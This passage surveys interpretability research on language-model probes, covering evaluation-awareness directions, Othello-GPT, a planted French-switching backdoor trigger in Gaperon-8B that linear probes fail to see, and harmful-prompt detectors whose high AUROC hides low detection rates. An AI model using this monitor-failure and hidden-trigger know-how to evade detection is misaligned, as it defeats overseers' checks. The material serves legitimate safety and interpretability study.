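Crossing removes only the confounds that the researcher varies independently of the concept. Devbunova's design varies format this way, but not source. To cover both, the researcher would need prompts from several sources for each combination of concept and format, and would keep some sources for testing, which is a form of cross-condition generalisation.

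Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it was being evaluated and six ways of telling it that it was in real use, then placed all 36 combinations around identical tasks to remove differences in source. The resulting directions still depended heavily on the framings. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. About 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing.

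The choice of framing also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of evaluation. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative results. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were fairly stable when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test prompts. A researcher using only one pair of framings could therefore have reported either trend. Even the 27% that all the directions share may not represent evaluation itself, because it could include anything else the six evaluation framings have in common, such as words about monitoring and scoring.

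## Boolean reasoning steps: separation fades while the probe still succeeds

Logic problems make it easier to separate a concept from format, because one template can produce both true and false cases. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) used nested expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))" to follow a model's activations as it reasoned. It compared probe accuracy with manifold capacity, a geometric measure of separation. Soon after the model worked out an intermediate value, capacity fell almost to the level expected for random labels, while a probe could still read the value with over 90% accuracy.

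The main experiment used 256 expressions, half of them true. Each was a tree of 31 operations on five levels. Ministral 3 8B, a small reasoning model, solved the operations in a fixed order, so that it had both inputs to each operation before it reached it. For each operation, it wrote a header, a "Logic" line with the two inputs, and a "Result" line with the answer. It got every operation right in 251 of the 256 expressions. When it had to answer immediately, it was right only about 60% of the time.

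The researchers took activations at the end of each header and at the end of the labels "Logic:" and "Result:", just before the model wrote the answer. They did this because an activation taken at the answer might only reflect the word "True" or "False". They grouped the 256 activations by the correct value of one operation at a time, so the same activations could be tested for any of the 31 values.

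### How manifold capacity works

Capacity depends on how many random dimensions are enough to keep two classes apart. In principle, one could measure it like this:

1. Project all the activations onto n randomly chosen dimensions.
2. Check whether some flat boundary through the origin puts every activation on the correct side.
3. Repeat with other random projections, and find the smallest n for which this works at least half the time. Call it N*.

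The capacity is the number of classes divided by N*, which for true and false is

α = 2 / N*

so a higher capacity means that fewer dimensions are needed. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, contrast this with a support vector machine, which finds the best boundary in the full space. Capacity describes the average case over random projections.

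In practice, a formula replaces the trial projections. Keep the activations for "true" as they are, reverse the sign of those for "false", and take every sum of the results with non-negative weights. These sums form a cone. Then

N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖²

where t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and Π(t) is the point in the cone nearest to t. If the classes are well separated, the signed activations point in similar directions. The cone is then narrow, its nearest point to a random t is usually close to the origin, and N* is small.

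Capacity ranges from about 2/M, when M points per class have random labels, to 2, when each class shrinks to a single point (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*). For 128 true and 128 false expressions, the random baseline is therefore 2/128, or about 0.016. Because the baseline falls as the sample grows, Cohen and colleagues compare capacity with its value for shuffled labels. In their image classifiers, capacity was at the baseline for raw pixels and about ten times higher in the last layers.

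The theory dates from *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), and *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied it to BERT. In that model, the capacity for distinguishing words fell from layer to layer as the activations came to include more context.

Measuring capacity doesn't involve training a probe, so the result can't depend on how one is trained. But confounded labels affect capacity as well as probes, so Chun and colleagues go too far when they write that measuring capacity eliminates the pitfalls of probing.

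### Two peaks in capacity

At layer 20 of 32 in Ministral, the capacity for an operation's value rose as the model wrote the text leading up to the answer, peaked just before the answer, and then dropped back towards the baseline. When the model reached the operation that took this value as an input, the capacity rose again, but to a lower peak.

Probe accuracy peaked at the same moments but fell much more slowly. A support vector machine trained on the same activations stayed above 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two operations, and logistic regression gave a similar curve.

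The drop in capacity concerns only how the value is represented at later tokens. The model doesn't overwrite the activations at the earlier answer, so attention heads can still copy information from them to any later token.

The layer-by-layer results fit this account. The first rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and had spread through the network by the "Result" label. During the next operation, capacity for the old value stayed fairly high in the early layers, but fell in the same middle layers and stayed low in later ones.

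The direction that separated true from false also changed. The direction while the model was solving an operation was mostly at right angles to the direction when it later used the result. At that later stage, left-hand inputs shared one direction and right-hand inputs shared another, wherever they were in the tree. The reported accuracy comes from probes fitted separately at each point in the text, so it doesn't show that a single probe could follow a value from one stage to the next.

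### Other models and hidden inputs

The same rise and fall in capacity appeared in two other models and in a task with more natural language. In that task, a model read a description of an applicant, checked four criteria such as age and savings, combined these into two groups, and decided whether the applicant was eligible. The table shows how many of the 256 problems each model solved without a mistake at any step.

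| Task | Model | Written reasoning | Every step right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B | fixed format | 251 |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B | fixed format | 242 |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | fixed format | 170 |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | fixed format | 256 |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | fixed format, inputs hidden | 256 |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | free sentences | 197 |
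| Eligibility | Qwen2.5-7B | free sentences | 111 |

The results with free sentences matter most because they show that the peaks don't depend on a rigid template. However, these replications measure only capacity. The comparison with probe accuracy comes from Ministral on the Boolean task, so it is less certain that capacity and probe accuracy diverge as much in other models or tasks.

The second peak might have had a trivial cause, since the model normally writes the two input values before combining them. Chun and colleagues therefore had Ministral name the inputs without giving their values, and in another version replace the whole expression on the "Logic" line with asterisks. Capacity for the inputs still rose. The same happened in the eligibility task when asterisks hid how the criteria combined, and Ministral still solved every problem. Writing the inputs out again is therefore not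 what makes them separable. (Each value was still in the text from when the model had first worked it out.)

### Retention or readiness

Chun and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy shows *retention*, meaning that the activations still contain the value, while high capacity shows *readiness*, meaning that the value is laid out for the model to compute with. They suggest that the model makes a few values separable when it needs them, then compresses them to free space in the residual stream.

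The different rates of decline don't require two states, though. The table gives the capacity and the approximate accuracy of a difference-of-means probe on new examples as the class means of the Gaussian clouds from the first section move closer together. The clouds have unit noise in 1,000 dimensions and 128 examples per class.

| Distance between means | Probe accuracy | N* | Capacity relative to random labels |
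| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 100% | 34 | 3.7 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 67 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 92% | 100 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 119 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 128 | 1.0 |

As the distance falls from 16 to 4, capacity loses about nine-tenths of its excess over the baseline, while accuracy falls only eight points, even though only the strength of one signal has changed. More noise from unrelated variables would have the same effect, and the next operation brings in new variables. The exact numbers won't carry over to Ministral, because its activations vary in far fewer directions than these clouds. But accuracy has a ceiling in any model, and capacity can keep rising after accuracy has reached it.

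Low capacity probably also does not prevent later layers from using a value. Capacity averages over random projections, but those layers have fixed weights that training has adapted to the activations. At a distance of 4, a layer with the right weights would read the class correctly 97.7% of the time despite the low capacity. The stable directions for left and right inputs seem to be better evidence than capacity that a value is ready to use, because they would let one set of weights read the left input of every operation.

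Some evidence suggests that this kind of geometry matters in practice. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared older and newer trained weights for 20 image-classifier architectures. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original task. But where the older weights had a higher effective dimension and utility (two of the quantities that determine N*), they did better on new classes. This isn't simply a benefit of high capacity, since a higher dimension *lowers* capacity when the other quantities stay the same.

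### What an intervention could add

The evidence for readiness comes from timing, prompt changes and correlations. No experiment in the main text or appendices intervenes on the activations. According to one caption, the hidden-value experiment confirms that separability of the inputs is "functionally necessary". The experiment shows that capacity rises even when the inputs are not written out, but the model might have solved the problems just as well if capacity had stayed low.

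The correlations are open to other explanations. With the "Logic" line hidden, operations with higher capacity also had higher accuracy, but the model's mistakes could produce this correlation even if separability played no part in the computation. The labels are the *correct* values, so if the model computes "false" where the answer is "true", its activation may lie among those for "false" but be labeled "true", which lowers capacity.

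Capacity for an input was higher when the current operation attended more to the position where the model had computed that input (a correlation of 0.723). Chun and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to values because they are separable. But they measured capacity at the token receiving the information, so attention is at least as likely to have made the value separable there by copying it.

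A direct test would replace the activation component for one input with the same component from a run where that input had the opposite value. Changing one input of "xor" should always change the result, while changing one input of "and" should change it only if the other input is true. If the model's results followed these rules, the model would be using the edited information.

Making this edit both at the peak and between the peaks wouldn't settle the dispute about readiness, because an edit between the peaks might fail only because the model later copies the original value from an earlier token. A better experiment would add variation in unrelated directions at the token where the model needs the value, lowering capacity while a probe remained accurate. If the model then made more mistakes than after an equally large edit that didn't change capacity, separability would matter beyond what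 the probe can read.

### Concept Energy during training

Separation and decodability can also diverge during training. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* under settings that changed their internal features either a little or a lot. Test accuracy rose in both cases, but capacity increased more when the features changed more.

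*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (November 2026), uses a different measure for language models. For each activation they calculate the gradient g of the prediction loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. They then train a probe for a concept and take the k directions that its weights define. The share of the gradient in those directions is

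π = (sum of squared lengths of g within the k directions) / (sum of squared lengths of g)

In d dimensions, k random directions would contain a share of k/d on average. The *optimisation engagement* is log₂(π / (k/d)), so each additional unit means the ratio doubles. *Concept Energy* is the engagement of the real probe's directions minus that of a probe trained on a control task with random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

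Activations in Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions and the part-of-speech probe defines 15 directions, so 15 random directions would contain about 1.5% of the gradient. From training step 64 onwards, the median Concept Energy for parts of speech was 0.38, which means the probe's directions contained about 30% more of the gradient than the control directions.

Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts, including word frequency, grammatical roles and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in selectivity. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. The two coincided in most of the remaining cases, and the peak came later only for parts of speech in Pythia-1B.

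This ordering depends heavily on using the *first* peak. Energy came first for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one when dated by the highest point of the curve, but for only 4 in each when dated by the point at which half the total energy had accumulated. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and taking the earliest of several makes the date earlier. Energy never clearly came first for parts of speech, the one concept with a single peak in every layer of both models. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two concepts, dependency length and depth, so their timing is less informative.

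The evidence is firmer that Concept Energy can fall while decodability stays high. For parts of speech and noun categories in Pythia-1B, energy peaked early and then declined, while selectivity levelled off near its maximum. For other concepts, such as word frequency, energy rose again late in training. How strongly the loss responds to a concept's directions can therefore change while the probe curve stays flat.

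A model can still be using a concept after the concept's energy falls. Suppose a model relies entirely on one direction to choose between "lock" and "locks", and is almost certain of the right answer. A small change along that direction would barely affect the loss, but reversing the direction would change the answer. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. Erasing the concept at successive checkpoints, with controls for the size of the edit, would show whether the model's dependence on it rises and falls with the energy.

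Behaviour can change at a different time from both measures. In Pythia-410M, the probe for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. These steps are too close together to tell which came first. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest only around step 1,414, so a probe could read much of the information needed for agreement roughly a thousand steps before the model's choices reflected it.

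## Bracket matching, Othello and a hidden trigger: probes checked against the mechanism

Researchers can work out exactly which variables a model needs to balance brackets, whereas with natural language they usually have to guess. After "([{}", only "[" can be closed next, because it is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings like this and compared the information probes could decode with the information the models relied on.

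The base models had two layers with one attention head each, and activations of 16 to 64 numbers. Their strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and harder variants went up to 40 types and a depth of 18. The main score was long-distance accuracy, which is how often a model predicts the right closing bracket when its partner is at least 10 positions back. The base models scored 98.2% to 100%. Sharma and colleagues studied three variables:

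- *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open.
- *Distance* is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.
- The *stack top* is the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

### Depth is readable, and removing it costs nothing

In the base model with 64-dimensional activations, a linear probe's depth estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.18 on unusually long strings and 0.38 on unusually deep ones. In the harder variants, probes explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the depth direction from those models' activations, long-distance accuracy didn't drop.

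They also removed directions that a probe had found for distance. The table gives the loss of accuracy in the base model.

| Directions removed (of 64) | Distance directions | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions does so much harm because the model has to distinguish 20 types of bracket in only 64 dimensions, so almost any direction carries information the output needs. Removing the distance directions does unusually little harm. But the probe could barely predict distance to begin with, with a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than always guessing the average.

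The test was unlikely to detect any use of depth, since the type of the next closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack. Depth matters at the limits, because a string can end only at depth 0, and at the maximum depth the next bracket must be a closing one. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure either decision, so a model could lose track of depth and still score perfectly.

The location of the edit also matters. The probes read the output of the last layer, and Sharma and colleagues seem to have removed the directions there too. Both attention heads have already run by that point and only the output layer remains, so the edit can't test whether the heads used depth.

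The stack top shows that removing a probe's direction can fail to detect a variable the model is certainly using. A probe on the same activations identified the stack top with 100% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction again had little effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. However, the output layer receives only the final activation, so that activation must encode the bracket's type if the model predicts the right closing bracket. If the edit left the answers intact, it can't have removed that information, and one direction would not be enough to hold 20 types anyway.

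### Attention knockout

Sharma and colleagues got a much clearer result by intervening on attention. At each token, an attention head gives every token it can see a score s and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

An attention head copies information from each token in proportion to that token's weight. *Attention knockout* blocks the link between two tokens by setting their score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero.

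In the harder variants, the second layer's head put over 98% of its attention on the stack top, compared with the less than 2% it would get if attention were spread equally over every token. Blocking this link lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

The random link is a weak control because it carried almost no attention. Knocking out a link with a weight of 0.985 also multiplies every other weight by about 67 (1/0.015), so the head starts copying from brackets it normally ignores. Some of the damage may come from this wrong information. Still, a model with another good source for the bracket's type would be unlikely to drop to almost zero.

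Knockout can miss a mechanism that sits in a different layer. One base model, trained from another random start, did about as well on the task, but the head that specialised in finding the bracket was in its first layer. Sharma and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained models to match a verb to its subject across up to three distracting nouns. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. In the fourth, they had to block it in both layers.

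### Activation patching

Knockout shows that a link matters, while *activation patching*, which Marks and Tegmark used to decide where to probe for truth, can show where information has arrived by each stage of the computation. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket in the bracket models' input, so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket for the original string. They then pasted in activations from the "clean" run on the original string, one token and one stage at a time. They scored each patch by its recovery, which, like the normalised indirect effect, is 0 if the pasted activation changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

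At the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, recovery was 0 at every stage before the second layer's attention and 1 at every stage after it. The 1 is not very informative because, as Sharma and colleagues point out in an appendix, no later step moves information between tokens, so the rest of the computation has to reproduce the clean output. The 0, however, means that the bracket's type has not reached this token in a usable form before the second layer's attention, although the model has it all along at the opening bracket.

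### The same directions may guide attention

An attention score is the dot product of a query, computed from the current token's activation, and a key, computed from the other token's activation. Sharma and colleagues passed their probe directions through the weights that produce queries and keys, and removed the resulting components. They used subspaces of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, presumably from the distance probe because the depth probe has only one direction. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 respectively. They infer that attention probably uses the geometry that had appeared unused at the output.

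The stack top is always the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, so an attention head could find it by comparing depths. A model could then need depth only to choose which token to attend to.

The large numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Sharma and colleagues report no random control for this edit, and removing 8 random directions from the residual stream had already reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. The directions also came from the output of the last layer, whereas the second layer's queries and keys are computed from the output of the first. A better test of whether the model uses depth and distance would be to remove them from the first layer's output and compare the effect with that of random removals.

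### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

In the bracket models, probes could decode variables that had no obvious effect on the output, but in the Othello model, a linear probe failed to decode something the model clearly used.

Othello is a board game on an 8-by-8 grid. Players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves so far, and its task was to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. When they left one of the four possible openings out of the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

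To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

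The linear probes' error rates show that they had learned which squares were empty but very little about colour. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, an error rate of 23.5%.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding the reason through a single neuron. On odd moves, the neuron seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even moves, it responded to the reverse. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the neuron was detecting the opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

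Write c = +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and p = +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Whether a disc belongs to the current player is then

m = c × p

If the model stores m along one direction, black and white discs both sit at +1 on half the moves and at −1 on the other half. The two colours therefore have the same average, and a linear probe can't separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can, because colour is the exclusive-or of "mine" and "black to move", which such a probe can compute. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had computed this exclusive-or. Probes trained only on odd moves or only on even moves were nearly perfect, and each worked fairly well on the other kind of move once Nanda flipped its answers.

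In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels systematically. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across layers and the result of using the probe to edit the board inside the model.

| Probe | Error reading the board | Errors in predicted moves after an edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 25.0% | not tested |
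| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.3% | 0.12 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.4% | 0.10 |

For the last column, they changed the colour of one disc in the model's activations and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The error in each test is the number of illegal moves the model predicted plus the number of legal moves it missed. Without an edit, the average error was 2.72.

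### What the Othello edits settle

The interventions are good evidence that the model uses the board, because they change its predictions in a specific and complicated way. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, where the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. But the edits don't show whether the representation is linear. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, and this worked almost exactly as well as adding a fixed direction. Their success had made a nonlinear representation look more plausible, but it is equally compatible with a linear one that the probe had recombined.

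Editing a single layer often isn't enough. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers in a row, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board. Nanda's early trials changed one layer, and in one game the edit worked properly only when moved from layer 4 to layer 3. Someone who tried only layer 4 in that game might have concluded that the direction had little effect.

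Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which quantity we say it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

The labels also determine how impressive an accuracy is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a "floor", the best accuracy of a classifier that uses only simple facts about the input. For Othello, the richest floor knows who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out which discs have changed colour. The probe's score is then

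(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Perfect accuracy is the right upper limit here because the moves completely determine the board. For black and white, the linear probe's accuracy is 0.74, below the floor of 0.80. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. This recovers 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, so the model must have computed most of the colour changes.

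Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.89, or 45% of the gap. This shortfall reflects the probe's limits more than missing information in Othello-GPT, because the activations determine almost perfectly who owns each disc, and the colour follows from that and whose turn it is. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the earlier work, where a nonlinear probe reached 98.7% accuracy.

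### Does the model always use the board?

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies found that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to choose legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often does not hold late in the game. From about move 30, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves when most squares are full.

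Editing the board still worked at that stage, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 on positions after move 30. The model was therefore still relying on the board, although the order in which probes succeed would suggest that it had stopped. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to correct it in later layers.

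Even when a probe can decode the board, the model's predictions may depend on more than the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the model trained on championship games. Two different openings can lead to the same position, with the same legal moves, but the model would predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised patterns. "Near-perfect" overstates the decoding accuracy for championship games, where Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares. Their championship model also predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

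Cao and colleagues also give a small example of probes and geometry disagreeing. Linear probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves in the model trained on random games, but a detector based only on the distance between activations at consecutive moves had an AUROC of about 0.68. An illegal move evidently changes the direction of the activation in a consistent way without changing that distance much. They leave open whether the model uses the directions their probes found.

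### A trigger that language probes do not see

A probe that misses something could be a serious problem when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour in a model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless case. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model with 32 layers, had planted a trigger in its training data. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

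Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger's effect with activation patching. The clean run contained the trigger, and the corrupted run had noise in place of its tokens. They measured the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Pasting the clean activation into the corrupted run at the last token had little effect in the earliest layers, but the effect rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. By then, attention had gathered the information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect. A feed-forward block in the final layer turned the signal into a preference for French words and accounted for about 62% of the total effect.

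They also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was close to 0 from layers 17 to 26 and returned to almost 1 only at the last layer.

The last token's activation carried the signal at every layer Kulumba and colleagues tested. When they replaced it with the activation from the corrupted run, the preference for French disappeared. The edit removed over 100% of the effect, meaning that the model favoured English even more than in the corrupted run. This was partly due to the noise, which made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of the 10 cases they inspected. Using common English words instead of noise gave a more believable reduction of about 95%, but they tried this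 only at layers 5, 15 and 31, all outside the range where the probes failed.

Replacing a whole activation is also a crude test, because it removes all the other information at that token. The patching results are better evidence, since damage can stop a model from writing French but seems unlikely to make it start. Pasting the clean activation into a corrupted run restored the preference for French in the middle layers too. The same procedure had no effect when the nine tokens were scrambled, so the individual tokens don't explain the result.

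### The attempt to find an orthogonal direction

Kulumba and colleagues' explanation is that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the one the model uses for ordinary French. To confirm this, they subtracted each English sentence's activation from its French translation's and averaged the 30 differences, planning to show that the trigger's signal had no component along this average. But the differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, their directions varied so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, there was no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The paper's abstract and conclusion nevertheless present the orthogonal encoding as a finding.

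The failure also doesn't prove that those layers have no French direction. In the Gaussian clouds from the first section, one direction separates the classes with 97.7% accuracy. But if each difference is taken between one point from each class, two such differences have a cosine of only about 16/2,016, or 0.008, because noise makes up nearly all of their length. The average of 30 differences would have a cosine of 0.44 with the separating direction. Thirty pairs of sentences may be too few for an activation of 4,096 numbers, although matching the sentences by meaning should remove some of the noise.

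A simpler explanation is that the probes' outputs were correct. In an ordinary French sentence, both the text so far and the next word are French, so the probes could have learned to detect either. In a triggered prompt, the text is English with some Latin at the end, and only the next word will be French. A probe for the language of the text should output "English" until the layers in which the model selects its next word. This would produce the observed pattern whether or not the trigger's signal is orthogonal to anything.

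Training a probe to distinguish triggered prompts from scrambled ones could separate these explanations. If the probe succeeded in layers 17 to 26, the signal would be linearly decodable there under a different label, just as the Othello board was. Comparing the probe's direction with the French direction, which was estimated from thousands of sentences, would then test the claim about orthogonality.

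### What a failed probe rules out

A failed linear probe shows that training found no direction that predicts one set of labels from one token's activation at one layer. In Othello-GPT, changing only the labels reduced the error rate from 25.0% to 0.4%. In the bracket models, a probe for the stack top would probably fail at the closing position before the second layer's attention. It would probably succeed there one layer later, and at the opening bracket from the start.

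Patching can help researchers choose a token and layer before they train a probe. It needs only two inputs that differ in the concept and lead to different outputs, not a theory of how the model encodes the concept. It can't supply the probe's labels, though. Patching one disc's colour in and out of Othello-GPT would have shown that the information was present, but not that the model stored it as "mine" and "yours". Nanda worked that out by looking at what a neuron responded to.

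Checking an unfamiliar model for a hidden trigger is harder, because someone who doesn't know the trigger can't construct the pair of inputs. They may have only general probes trained on ordinary text, such as a language probe. In Gaperon's middle layers, such a probe can give a confident negative when the model is about to do what the probe was meant to detect.

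## Harmful prompts and lies: what a detector's accuracy leaves out

Someone who wants to block harmful prompts or catch a model's lies may not care how the model represents harm or deception. A probe that reacts to the typical wording of harmful prompts is useful as long as they keep that wording, whether or not the model represents harmfulness. A model may also represent harmfulness even when a detector is useless because its cut-off is in the wrong place. Papers on safety probes often use one number, usually an AUROC, to support both the claim that the detector works and the claim that the model represents the concept.

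### Why a high AUROC can go with a low detection rate

A service that screens millions of prompts must flag few harmless ones, so its operators need to know the probe's detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. To measure this, they set the cut-off so that the probe flags, say, 1% of harmless prompts, and then count the share of harmful prompts it flags.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 2.33 apart. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, a study of probes that predict factual errors, give the standard formula for such scores. In terms of the Fisher ratio F from the first section, it is

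AUROC = Φ(√F)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. Here F is 2.33²/2, or 2.71, and the AUROC is 0.95. But only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so the cut-off for 1% false positives falls exactly on the average harmful prompt. The probe misses half of them.

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones. The probe catches 50 of these and flags 999 harmless prompts, so 95% of its alarms are false.

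The same AUROC can also correspond to very different detection rates. If the harmful scores had a standard deviation of 2 and the averages were far enough apart to keep the AUROC at 0.95, the probe would catch 75% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same AUROC, it would catch 16%.

### Tracking margins across layers

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, built a detector of harmful prompts from margins at every layer of a model. At the last token of the prompt, they computed three margins per layer, each positive on the safe side:

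- the distance to the average harmful prompt minus the distance to the average safe one
- the same comparison using the eight nearest training prompts of each class
- the score of a logistic regression probe

Each margin, plotted across the layers, forms a curve. Sim and Park summarised each curve with 13 numbers, such as its lowest point and the share of layers where the margin is on the harmful side, and trained a final classifier on all 39 numbers from the three curves.

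Across seven safety benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Geometry-Lite had an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.933 for a probe on the final layer and 0.941 for a probe on the best single layer. The table gives detection rates in percent. Sim and Park picked out the three hard benchmarks before comparing methods.

| Prompts | False positives | Final-layer probe | Best single-layer probe | Geometry-Lite |
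| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1% | not reported | 34.1 | 40.9 |
| All | 5% | not reported | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| Hard benchmarks | 1% | not reported | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Hard benchmarks | 5% | not reported | 43.5 | 48.4 |
| Least certain 30% | 1% | 6.3 | 7.7 | 15.9 |
| Least certain 30% | 5% | 20.1 | 22.6 | 33.5 |

Geometry-Lite's AUROC is only 0.014 higher than the best single layer's, but it detects nearly seven percentage points more harmful prompts at 1% false positives. Both methods detect fewer than their AUROCs would predict if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width (about 53% and 45%). On the hard benchmarks, Geometry-Lite's advantage at 1% false positives almost disappears. The last two rows overstate its advantage, because Sim and Park selected those prompts for being close to the best single-layer probe's boundary.

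Most of the gain comes from using many layers. A classifier that combined the raw probe scores from every layer had an AUROC of 0.954 and caught 38.5% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. Of the 39 summaries, those describing the margin's position also gave an AUROC of 0.954, while those describing its movement from layer to layer gave only 0.900.

When Sim and Park left one of the three hard benchmarks out of training, the distance to class averages scored an average AUROC of 0.837 on it, against 0.821 for the full detector. In the later layers, √F for the logistic probe's margin fell from 2.80 on the training prompts to 0.85 on the left-out benchmark, while √F for the class-average margin fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Sim and Park conclude that optimised boundaries transfer less reliably.

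Overfitting and the difficulty of the hard benchmarks, though, account for more of the probe's drop than the change of benchmark does. The figure of 2.80 was measured on the prompts used to fit the probe, and a probe can separate its training prompts by a wide margin even when the labels are random. When the hard benchmarks were included in training, √F on new prompts from them was only about 1.07 (converted to the same scale).

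### Toxicity classifiers under simulated drift

A detector can also fail because the model changes after the detector is trained. Sahoo and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They scaled each comment's last-token activation to length 1 and trained a logistic regression classifier on these activations. Then, instead of updating a model, they altered the test activations by adding random noise to every number, adding one fixed vector to all of them, or rotating them.

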